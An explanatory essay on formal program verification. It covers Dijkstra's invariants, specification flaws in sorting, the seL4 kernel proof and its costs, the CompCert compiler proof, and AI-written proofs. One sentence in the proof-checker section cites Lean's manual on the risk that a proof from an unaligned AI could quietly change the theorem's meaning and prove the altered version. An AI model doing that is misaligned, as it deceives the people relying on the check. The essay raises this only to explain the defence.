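# The gap between the software we can build and the software we can prove correct

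## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program has a stated property. The property comes from a specification, which defines precisely what the program should do, but usually not how. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the meaning of the program's instructions to the conclusion that the program meets the specification, and it holds for every input the specification covers.

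Programmers routinely build systems with millions of lines of code, but for a long time full machine-checked proofs covered only programs of up to around ten thousand lines. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), the standard example, presents a proof for an operating-system kernel (the most privileged part of the system) with 8,700 lines of C code. The gap is between the software people can build and the software they can prove has the properties they want.

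### Tests and proofs

Most programmers check a program by testing: they run it on some inputs and look at the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, worked out what a complete test would take for one small component, a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of such integers, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform hardly any of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Hence Dijkstra's much-repeated remark that testing can show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". (There is an exception, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* spells out. If the set of inputs is small enough to try every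 one, then trying every one is a proof.)

We can prove a program correct without testing every input by reasoning about the program's text. One of Dijkstra's examples is a program that finds the remainder of a divided by d, for whole numbers a ≥ 0 and d > 0, using only doubling, halving and subtraction. It starts with r = a and dd = d, and doubles dd until dd is larger than r. Then, while dd is larger than d, it halves dd and subtracts dd from r if dd is no larger than r. With a = 100 and d = 7, dd doubles to 14, 28, 56 and then 112. As dd is halved back to 7, r falls from 100 to 44, then 16, then 2, which is the remainder.

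That run shows only that the program works for 100 and 7. Proving that it works for all numbers requires an invariant, a condition that every step of a program must preserve. Here the condition is 0 ≤ r < dd, and a "step" is one pass through the pair of instructions. Suppose the condition holds before a pass. Halving dd gives 0 ≤ r < 2·dd. If dd ≤ r, the program subtracts dd from r, which brings r below dd without making it negative. If dd > r, the program leaves r unchanged. In both cases 0 ≤ r < dd holds again. The condition held when the doubling stopped and every pass preserves it, so it still holds at the end, when dd = d. The result therefore lies between 0 and d − 1. Since the program only subtracted multiples of d from a, the result is the remainder. The proof doesn't depend on particular values of a or d, so its two cases cover infinitely many inputs.

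### The proof checker

A reader can check Dijkstra's argument in a minute or two, but a proof about a real program may run to many thousands of lines of tedious case distinctions, and human readers would miss mistakes in it. Verification engineers therefore write their proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. Its core is a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects each proof.

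Finding a proof is a very different task from checking one. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof to a certificate in cryptography: a person, a search program or an AI can use any method to find it, and a small checker then verifies it. Because the finder need not be trustworthy, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best applications of language models. If a model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

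The checker might also have a bug. According to the course page *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the need for trust can't be eliminated, so the aim is to concentrate trust in code small enough to inspect. Isabelle can also export its proofs for a separate small program to check again. A subtler risk is that a submitted file changes the meaning of the theorem and then proves the changed version. Lean's reference manual recommends that in high-risk cases, including proofs from an "unaligned AI", users write the theorem statement in a trusted environment and check the submitted proof against it.

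### What "sorted" has to mean

A checker is only as useful as the statement it checks. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), by Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote the seL4 proof, shows how even a very simple specification can go wrong. Its example is sort(), a function that takes a list of integers and returns them in increasing order. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Heiser therefore also requires the output to be a list of integers as long as the input. A useless program can still satisfy both requirements by ignoring the values it receives and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, where n is the length of the input.

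Suppose the specification also requires that every element of the output occurs in the input. This rules out the counting program. It still allows a program that returns [0,0,1] for the input [1,0,1], even though the input has one 0 and two 1s.

| Output for the input [1,0,1] | Right length, in order | Every output element occurs in the input | Same count of each element |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1,2] | yes | no | no |
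| [0,0,1] | yes | yes | no |
| [0,1,1] | yes | yes | yes |

The missing condition is that each integer occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Heiser declined to write this one in symbols, for fear of getting it wrong, and the caution was reasonable. The same post contains the remark that the earlier conditions would be enough if all the input numbers were different. They would not be: a program that returns [1,1,1] for [1,2,3] satisfies every one of them. (Requiring each output element to be strictly larger than the one before would repair this.)

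Software Foundations' *Sort*, a chapter in an online textbook for Rocq, gives the complete specification of a sorting program in one line: for every list, the output is sorted and is a permutation of the input. A companion chapter, *Multiset*, expresses the permutation requirement by counting how often each element occurs. The textbook also defines "sorted" in more than one way, by comparing neighbours and by comparing any two positions, and asks students to prove that the definitions agree. Such a proof raises confidence in the specification, but, in the words of the 2019 version of *Sort*, "you can't prove that you have the right specification". Although the definitions are equivalent, the program's correctness proof is easy with the one about neighbours and hard with the one about positions.

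A program is functionally correct if it does everything its specification says and nothing else. How much this guarantees depends on the specification. The code of sort() is the same whether one proves the weakest set of conditions or the full set, but the proof grows with each condition. Researchers often compare verification efforts by their proof-to-code ratio, which is lines of proof divided by lines of program. Heiser criticized this measure, which means very little unless one also looks at the specification.

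Verification engineers often prove less than functional correctness, and even that can be useful. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, tried to verify TimSort, the main sorting program in Java's standard library, and found that it could crash. TimSort divides its input into sorted stretches and keeps a list of their lengths. The intended invariant was that each length exceeds both the next one and the sum of the next two. To restore it after adding a stretch, the program checked only the end of the list. For example, if the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, the program merges the stretches of 25 and 20 into one of 45, then stops because 80 > 45 + 30 and 45 > 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant is still broken earlier in the list.

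TimSort's programmers had used the invariant to calculate how much room the list needed, and reserved 40 places for large inputs. On a specially built array of 67,108,864 elements, the program needed 41 and crashed. Java's maintainers had responded to an earlier crash report by enlarging one of the reserved sizes, which did not fix the underlying error. De Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services using TimSort "well into the billions". The researchers corrected the code and proved that the new version always finishes without crashing, but they did not prove that it sorts.

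### Larger programs and what they rest on

Conditions on an output suit a function like sort(), which runs once and returns an answer. A kernel keeps running and reacts to events, so its specification is more like a simplified model of the kernel. A refinement proof shows that this model allows every behaviour of the detailed program. Klein and colleagues matched states of the C program with states of the model, then showed that for each step the program can take, the model has a corresponding step to a matching state. Suppose the model allows the kernel to run any task that is ready. A program that always picks the ready task at the head of a queue refines the model, but one that sometimes picks a task that has already ended does not. Once engineers have a refinement proof, they can prove many further properties of the simpler model and know that those properties also hold for the C code.

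Refinement proofs also need invariants, and all of a kernel's code has to preserve them. If the kernel keeps its tasks in a linked list, the engineers have to show that no kernel code damages the links, including code that has nothing to do with tasks.

In interactive proof, a person or an AI supplies these steps and the computer checks them, as in the seL4 proof. In automated proof, a solver finds the steps itself, usually with hints from the programmer, such as the invariants. Dafny and Verus are programming languages and tools built around such solvers. In practice, the two methods overlap. KeY, the tool used for the TimSort proof, typically finds over 99% of proof steps by itself, but that proof took more than two million steps, and people supplied thousands of them. Heiser thinks automated proof takes relatively little effort when it works, but can handle only much simpler specifications.

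Every proof also relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be right, without proof, for the guarantee to hold. In 2009, seL4's trusted computing base included the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), some hand-written low-level code, the start-up code and the hardware.

Dijkstra's remainder program shows what can happen when an assumption of this sort fails. The proof is correct, but it assumes exact whole-number arithmetic, which Dijkstra said the program needs in the range from 0 to 2a. A machine with 32-bit signed integers, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647, can't provide that range when a = 1,500,000,000. If d = 1, dd doubles up to 1,073,741,824, which is still below a, and the next doubling should give 2,147,483,648, one more than the maximum. If the machine's integers wrap around, as Java's do, dd becomes a large negative number, then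 0, and the program keeps doubling 0 forever.

### Three senses of the gap

People who complain that we can build software we can't prove correct may mean any of three problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Proving a program correct is laborious even when everyone agrees on the specification. Dijkstra called the length of a proof for one simple search loop infuriating, and did not dare to suggest that programmers should supply such a proof for every loop they write. More than half a century later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) still identifies hand-written proofs as the one persistent reason verified software is rare.

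The specification gap concerns whether anyone can state the property a program should have. People can do this for sort() if they are careful. But Shuvendu Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that even "remove duplicates" has two readings. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one user wants [1,2,3,4] and another wants [1,3,4], and only the user can say which is right. Experts do not reliably catch bad specifications either. Lahiri cites a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", even though returning an empty list always satisfies it. It is not clear how one would specify a readable page layout or a fair ranking of search results.

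The model gap concerns whether the mathematical world of the proof matches the machine and its surroundings. The endless doubling of 0 belongs here.

Each gap may have structural causes, incidental causes or both. A structural cause would persist however much labour or money people applied, while better tools, more skilled people or different incentives would remove an incidental one. The causes Kleppmann gives for the rarity of proof are mostly incidental: the work takes PhD-level training, perhaps a few hundred people in the world can do it (Kleppmann's "wild guess"), and bugs harm users rather than developers, so developers have little reason to pay to prevent them.

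Much of the model gap is incidental too. Anyone can redo Dijkstra's proof for 32-bit arithmetic by adding a limit on the value of *a*. Klein and colleagues attributed seL4's unproved assumptions to limited resources rather than the method. Their research group, Trustworthy Systems, later eliminated the assumption that the compiler was correct by verifying the machine code it produced. But *The Proof*, the group's account of what it assumed, also describes a "fundamental theoretical limit": some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and people have to validate them by other means. For example, a cosmic ray can change a bit of memory whatever has been proved about the program. This part of the gap is structural, though it also limits testing.

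Part of the specification gap seems structural, because no proof can show that a formal statement matches what a person wants. Labour still helps somewhat, as do the textbook's rival definitions of "sorted". The cost gap looks the most incidental of the three. But if the work of proof grows faster than the program, cheaper labour will let us prove larger programs correct, and those will still lag behind the programs we can build.

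AI can now do some of that labour with little human effort, so these guesses can be tested. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex write proofs better than systems built for the purpose. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) concludes that the bottleneck therefore moves to autoformalisation, in which AI translates ordinary language into statements or proofs that a proof assistant can check. A translated specification has to accept every correct output and reject every incorrect one, which the early versions of the specification for sort() did not do. Kleppmann expects the same shift but is not worried about it, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is true of sort(), but whether it is true of most software depends on how much of it is as easy to specify as sort() and how much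 is as hard as "remove duplicates" or harder.

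## What proving the seL4 kernel took

A kernel is harder to specify than sort(), but its job is settled enough that experts can specify it. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only what has to run in the processor's privileged mode and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (Heiser, 2026) puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

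seL4 switches the processor between threads (running tasks), controls which memory each program can reach, and carries messages between programs. To use almost any of these services, a program needs a capability, a token that identifies one object, such as a block of memory, and the ways its holder may use it. Nothing protects the rest of the machine from a mistake in privileged code, which is why the team, based in Sydney, started with the kernel.

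### From the specification to the machine code

The abstract specification is at the top of the chain and defines the effect of every call to the kernel, down to the binary format of its arguments. Klein and colleagues reported that it has about 4,900 lines of Isabelle, which is more than half the length of the C code. It is too long to check at a glance, unlike the one-line specification of sort().

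The executable specification comes next and defines how the kernel does these things. The programmers wrote a prototype in Haskell, ran real programs on it in a simulator, and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) illustrates how the levels differ with the scheduler, which picks the next thread to run. The abstract specification allows any ready thread, and the executable specification narrows this to a search through queues, from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code builds the queues out of pointers. The queues make the search fast, but they duplicate information in each thread's record, so the engineers had to prove that the queues and the records always agree.

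The seL4 team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The proof assumes that user programs may do anything with the memory they can access, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

Most of the work went into invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. Memory reuse shows why there are so many. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory for something new, it must ensure that no reference to the old contents remains anywhere. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks only whether the block's own capability has descendants. This check takes one pointer comparison.

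That comparison is enough only because several invariants hold. Every object that refers to other objects has a capability somewhere, and any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's capability. So if the block's capability has no descendants, nothing in the block still refers to anything. Another invariant says that if x refers to y, there is a way back from y to x. So if an object refers to nothing, nothing refers to it, and the kernel can safely reuse its memory. The engineers had to prove that every kernel operation preserves these invariants.

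The proof about the C code still relied on the compiler being correct. The team first tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed. It crashed because the team's instructions to the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one file, relied on how GCC, the usual compiler, behaves. A more fundamental problem was that, as the team understood it, CompCert's guarantee holds only for code that obeys the C standard, and kernels deliberately break the standard in places, for example by treating a number as a memory address.

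So the team checked GCC's output instead. A tool translates the machine code of each function into logic, using a model of the Arm processor that other researchers had tested against real chips. Automated solvers then try to prove that the machine code refines the C function. By 2014 this worked for every function in the original proof when GCC optimised only lightly, but light optimisation typically made kernel calls 15–25% slower. At the kernel's normal optimisation level, it worked for 214 of 266 functions.

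### Proving that the specification isolates programs

None of this shows that the specification is good. A kernel could match its specification and still let one program read another's secrets. The team therefore proved that seL4 enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn information without authorisation). Most of availability (a program cannot deny others their resources) follows from these two properties, because fully isolated programs cannot take each other's memory. A separate analysis of the machine code gives an upper limit on how long each kernel operation can take.

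The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months. The engineers proved integrity for the specification, and refinement extends it to the C code, so they never had to look at the C. They estimated that a proof done directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

Refinement does not preserve confidentiality in the same way. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to run either thread A or thread B next. A kernel that runs A when a secret bit is 0 and B when it is 1 refines that specification, but it leaks the bit to anyone who can see which thread ran. The team had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler and proving confidentiality brought the total to 40.7 person-months.

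Slides from NICTA (2013), the research organisation where the team then worked, list the limits of the result's first version: devices could not write directly to memory, the kernel delivered no device interrupts, and the theorem did not cover leaks through timing.

### What the effort figures count

Published figures for the original project range from 2 to 25 person-years because they measure different things. The smaller figures below come from Klein and colleagues, and the largest comes from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010).

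| Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing, programming, documenting and testing the kernel |
| 11 | The two refinement proofs (8 for the executable specification, 3 for the C code) |
| 20.5 | The refinement proofs, plus 9 for reusable tools and libraries and about 0.5 for the formal specifications |
| 22.7 | The kernel and its proof, including the tools |
| About 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work the team did not use |

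Klein rounds the effort spent on the kernel proof itself to about twelve person-years. By that count, proving the kernel took five times as much work as building it. Including the work on the tools, it took nine times as much.

The proof had about 200,000 lines in 2009, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The two refinement proofs account for 165,000 of the lines. Frameworks, libraries and proofs generated by tools make up the rest. The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the start-up code, so there are 22 lines of refinement proof for each line of verified code.

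The published costs per line cover different amounts of work. Klein and colleagues give $362 per line for all 22.7 person-years, which include work on the tools. Klein had earlier given $700 for 25 person-years and just under $350 for 12, which leave out the tools. The two figures near $350 are therefore not the same result. Over 8,700 lines, the later one implies a cost of about $140,000 per person-year and the earlier one about $250,000.

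Either figure is well below the usual comparison of $1,000 per line, an industry rule of thumb for software certified at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, since the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties rather than functional correctness, and certification involves more than verification. However, EAL6 requires a proof only about the software's design, not about its code.

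Pistachio, an earlier unverified microkernel from Karlsruhe, took about 6 person-years. seL4 took 13.7 without the tools, or 2.3 times as much, and nearly four times as much with them. The team claimed that verification only doubles the effort, because it thought it could build and prove another kernel in 8 person-years, and a standard formula based on code size gave 4 for a kernel like seL4 with no assurance. Both figures are estimates, and Klein's version of the claim assumed the same experienced team.

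### The bugs

Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. Around half corrected mistakes in the design or algorithms, such as missing checks on user input. The other half made the proof easier.

The C code had 160 known bugs. Early users and testers found 16, and the proof exposed the other 144. These counts are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, because the 16 came from student projects, a port to Intel processors and other early use, before the C proof had properly begun. Most of the C bugs were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer forgot to update. In one, the code checked for an active interrupt by comparing a value with 0, although Arm's interrupt controller signals "none" with 255. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

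The proof also revealed mistakes in code that experts had tuned by hand. The fast path, a shortcut for the most common messages between programs, took 224 processor cycles before verification, but it handled a few rare cases wrongly. The checks added to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles. Later tuning cut the verified version's time to 227 cycles, while the best unverified version took 188.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The Foundation supports the project and has an interest in saying so, but it also reports defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proofs leave out, including start-up code and assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026, release 17.0.0 fixed a batch of issues in unverified configurations and in code outside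 the scope of the proofs. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of them.

### A kernel shaped to suit its proof

The team designed seL4 so that a proof would be possible, rather than proving an existing kernel correct. Some of the design choices are unusual.

seL4 has no heap, the pool of spare memory from which most kernels take space as they need it. At start-up it hands all free memory to the first user program. If a program wants a new thread, it has to give the kernel some of its own memory to hold the thread's record. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and the engineers had to prove only that the mechanism works, not that anyone shares out memory sensibly. But somebody still has to write the program that does the sharing, and the rest of the system still depends on it.

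Most kernel calls have two phases. The first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, and the second does the work and cannot fail. The engineers therefore did not have to prove that the kernel correctly undoes a half-finished operation.

Concurrency is the hardest thing to avoid. If other code can run between two steps of an operation, the first step must leave the system in a valid state for any code that might run, and that code must leave it in a valid state for the second step. seL4 mostly ignores interrupts while the kernel is running. During a few long operations, it checks at chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, the kernel leaves the operation, handles the interrupt, and restarts the system call, repeating all its checks.

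Designing the kernel for proof lengthened its worst-case response to interrupts. On the team's test board, the kernel was guaranteed to respond within 481 microseconds. The team thought it could cut this to about 60 if the kernel didn't have to be proved correct, close to the 41 it calculated for QNX, a commercial real-time system. But each additional point where the kernel could handle interrupts would have needed new invariants, most of them hard to prove.

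The programmers also gave up parts of C, including "goto" and pointers to local variables. They found some of the discipline useful apart from the proof. Klein and colleagues recommend writing a prototype first, even to teams with no interest in proof, because doing so seems to have saved the seL4 team money.

### Changing verified code

After each change to the code, an automated system rechecks all the proofs and lists those that no longer hold. People then have to repair the broken ones, and the effort this takes varies enormously.

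| Change | Size | Effort to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | A day's design and programming | Under a week |
| Fast path for messages | 287 lines of C | 5 person-months |
| New scheduling method | Small edits wherever the kernel uses the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Single-use reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
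| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Changed 12% of the prototype and added 37% | 1.5–2 person-years |

Adding reply capabilities to the kernel took 17% as much effort as the original proof. A reply capability lets a program answer a message once, after which the kernel deletes it. Before this change, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Now it did so in the middle of passing messages, so the engineers had to prove that those conditions held along many new paths through the code, and some of the conditions turned out to be false there.

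The effort a change takes therefore depends more on how many invariants it disturbs than on its size. A small, tightly interwoven kernel is close to the worst case. Klein expected ordinary applications to be easier to verify for their size, because they divide more cleanly into parts, but Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Maintaining the verified code at least requires little bug fixing, because hardly any bugs are left.

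### The proof since 2009

The team finished the functional correctness proof on 29 July 2009. The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014, and Heiser reports that the proofs alone were well over a million lines by 2026. The kernel grew by less than half over the same period. Most of the new material comes from additional properties, features and processor types.

Moving to a new processor can require new proof techniques as well as more labour. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in 2026. On those chips the kernel also manages virtual processors and floating-point units. Their contents can stay in the chip's registers after the kernel switches to another program, which could expose one program's data to the next. The proof needed new techniques to deal with this, according to the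 seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

Another large extension, MCS, is for machines such as cars, where critical and less critical tasks share a processor. It lets a system designer strictly limit each task's processor time. In March 2026 Heiser expected its verification to take until 2027, but by the end of July Proofcraft had proved functional correctness for MCS on RISC-V, an open processor design. The company's next job is to move that proof to 64-bit Arm.

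The largest gap in the proofs is that they cover only a kernel running on one processor core, while almost every modern computer has several. In *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, a talk by a Proofcraft engineer, Lewis (2024) introduces seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel, with an asterisk that reads "only when running on a single core". An unverified multicore version has existed for years.

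The current plan is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which avoids much of the concurrency inside the kernel. The design may also be faster. Researchers at UNSW Sydney found that the lock in the existing multicore version can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the verification project to finish in the third quarter of 2028, nineteen years after the original proof.

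### What remains on trust, and what the proof buys

Where the machine-code proof applies, it removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, but the other assumptions of the 2009 proof remain, including that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that people review the low-level software parts thoroughly by hand.

The hardware assumption can fail in mundane ways. On one development board, the team often saw interrupts that the kernel had switched off. This could not happen in the proof's model of the hardware, so any code to handle it counted as dead code that should be deleted. The team could change the model to allow for the fault, but only after someone had noticed it.

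The best-known practical test of seL4 took place at the 2021 DEF CON security conference, where DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers to "steal this drone". Nobody compromised the drone's seL4-based system. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since a failed attack at one event does not show how much of the protection came from the proof and how much from the rest of the design.

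The Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, beginning with the ONVO L60. Heiser also lists an aircraft-to-ground communication system and national security systems among its uses. But most successful deployments so far have involved seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates from their university. The kernel, which Heiser calls "the assembly language of OSes", has no file system, network software or device drivers.

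Most importantly for the gap, a proof about 10,000 lines of code can help secure a system of millions. Klein described an early design for a terminal that connects to either of two secret networks but must never let information pass between them. Each connection runs through a copy of Linux, which has about a million lines of code. A manager program of about 2,000 lines gives that copy access to only one network. When the user switches networks, the manager destroys the copy, clears the network cards and starts a new copy. Nobody has to trust Linux because the kernel confines it, so only the manager needs a proof of its own.

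In 2010 Klein had not yet formally connected every level of that design. Isolation can stop a car's entertainment system from interfering with its brakes, but more proof about the kernel would not make the braking software correct.

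## What the proof of the CompCert compiler achieved

The original seL4 proof is about C code and relies on the compiler being correct. But compilers usually rearrange a program to make it faster, and a compiler bug can make a correct program incorrect without warning. The proof about the C code is then still valid, but the program that runs may not have the proved property.

Compilers can get even very simple code wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tried a function that sets x to 1 and y to 255 and returns whether x is greater than y. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return "true".

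Makers of safety-critical software often guarded against such bugs by switching off all optimisations, which makes the program slow, and reviewing the machine code by hand, which takes a long time. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes proving the compiler correct instead. Xavier Leroy's team wrote most of CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, in the proof assistant Rocq and proved it correct there.

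### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose CompCert translates a source program S into a compiled program C without reporting an error. The theorem guarantees that if S never does anything that C's rules leave undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then C behaves as S allows. In Leroy's notation, S ⇓ B means that running S produces the behaviour B, and the theorem for all S, C and B is:

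Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B and B ∉ Wrong ⟹ C ⇓ B

"Wrong" is the set of behaviours in which the program does something undefined. A behaviour consists of the ordered sequence of the program's inputs and outputs, and whether and how the program ends.

Each part of the theorem's statement limits its guarantee. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, much as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a weak specification of sort(). Only testing shows whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile. If the source program does something undefined, the theorem doesn't cover what the compiled program does after that. Behaviour, as the theorem defines it, doesn't include running time, so compilation could introduce a timing leak without violating the theorem.

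Within those limits, one proof covers every program that CompCert compiles. If engineers prove that a C program's behaviour meets some specification, the compiled program meets it too. CompCert also preserves any bugs in the C program. A compiler is easier to specify than most software of its size because language standards and processor manuals already describe what programs mean, though they do so in prose, which Leroy's team had to turn into mathematics.

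### One pass at a time

A compiler works in passes, each making one kind of change to the program. CompCert had 14 passes in 2009 and now has 15, with eight intermediate languages between C and assembly code. If every pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole chain, so the team could prove each pass separately, whereas seL4's invariants could not be divided as cleanly. Leroy reports that a pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines of Rocq.

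The proof of each pass uses a simulation argument, which matches states and steps as seL4's refinement proofs do, but in the opposite direction. The engineers define when two states match, then show that for each step of the original program, the translated program can take steps that have the same inputs and outputs and lead to a matching state. This direction is easier, and Leroy could use it because the languages involved are deterministic. Given the same inputs, the compiled program has only one possible behaviour, so a proof that it can behave correctly is also a proof that it does.

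Register allocation is a good example. Before this pass, a program can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots it calculates with. The pass assigns variables to registers and reuses a register when it can. In the program below, a and y share register R1, while b and x share R2.

| Original step | Compiled step | Variables afterwards | Registers afterwards | Still needed |
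|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (start) | a = 3, b = 4 | R1 = 3, R2 = 4 | a, b |
| x = a + b | R2 = R1 + R2 | a = 3, b = 4, x = 7 | R1 = 3, R2 = 7 | a, x |
| y = x × a | R1 = R2 × R1 | a = 3, b = 4, x = 7, y = 21 | R1 = 21, R2 = 7 | y |
| return y | return R1 | | | |

Leroy's definition of "matching" requires a variable to equal the contents of its register only while the variable is live, meaning the program may still read its current value. A definition that covered every variable would fail after the first addition, when b is still 4 but R2 holds 7. This mismatch is harmless because the program never reads b again.

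Suppose the states match before an arithmetic step. The step reads only live variables, so both programs calculate the same result, and the compiled program puts it in the result's register. Any other variable that is live after the step was also live before it, so its register already held the right value. The step can't have overwritten that register, because the pass never assigns one register to two variables that are live at the same time. So the states still match after the step. If the program never uses the result, the compiler can delete the step. The full proof has a similar case for every other kind of instruction.

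### Checking each result instead of the method

This argument relies on the assignment obeying the rule about live variables, but not on how the compiler found it. Finding a good assignment is hard. It amounts to colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, and compilers use intricate rules of thumb to do this. Leroy judged CompCert's difficult to prove correct.

CompCert therefore leaves the search to an unproved program and uses a small program, the validator, to check the assignment. If the check fails, compilation stops. The team proved that any assignment the validator accepts is correct, so the combination is as trustworthy as a fully proved pass.

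Using a validator often takes less work because the proof has to cover only the check, which may be far simpler than the search. Programmers can also rewrite the search without changing the proof. Proof checkers rely on the same difference between checking and searching. However, the check has to run at every compilation, and for some kinds of translation no validator can recognise every correct result. The seL4 team used this kind of validation to check the machine code produced by GCC, a compiler that other people had written.

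### The effort

The 2009 version took about three person-years, spread over five years, and 42,000 lines of Rocq. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) divides these into about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 for the meanings of the languages and 32,000 for the proof, or more than five lines of proof per line of compiler. seL4 has about 19 lines of refinement proof for each line of C in the kernel, or 22 counting only the C that the proof covers. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because Leroy's team wrote the compiler in Rocq's own programming language, which made it much easier to reason about than C code full of pointers.

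Later figures come from Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), the Hasp Project's slides *Formal Verification of Compilers*, and *CompCert4Lean* (2026). The figures in *CompCert4Lean* cover the parts of CompCert 3.17 that Wang, Chen and colleagues translated into Lean.

| Year | Lines of Rocq | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 42,000 | 3 |
| 2011 | 50,000 | 4 |
| 2018 | About 100,000 | 6 |
| 2026 | 149,038 | – |

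The line counts may not be fully comparable, because the 2009 figure excludes comments and blank lines. The first three rows imply roughly 12,500 to 17,000 lines per person-year. The seL4 refinement proofs come to 15,000, which suggests that experts were about equally productive in both projects and that their productivity changed little in a decade.

AI has since changed how much work it takes to prove a compiler correct. The best 2024 AI system listed in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* proved 48% of a sample of 118 CompCert theorems. In 2026, Wang and colleagues rebuilt CompCert's verified core in Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing AI agents. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a proof for another compiler, CertiCoq, that took days instead of months.

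### What random testing found

The best independent evidence about CompCert comes from a study of bugs in a range of C compilers. Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables, and compared the checksum that each printed of its final state. If one checksum differed from the majority, the compiler that produced that executable probably had a bug.

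This works only if every test program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choice left to the compiler, and Csmith's programs could not depend on any of them. Csmith analysed each program while generating it, discarded unsafe pieces, and added runtime checks, for example to prevent arithmetic overflow.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other leading open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Switching off optimisation did not prevent 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs.

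CompCert also silently produced wrong code, because of six bugs in its unproved front end, which turns C text into the form that the proved passes start from. In one case, the compiled program got the wrong answer when it compared −1 with a value that was always 0 or 1. Leroy's team responded partly by extending the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

Two more bugs came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserved memory contained the number 44,432, which was too large for its 16-bit field. The model had left out the size limit, so the proof didn't exclude the instruction. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected it.

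Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the proved optimisations are, although they had found such bugs in all the other compilers. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code bugs with Csmith.

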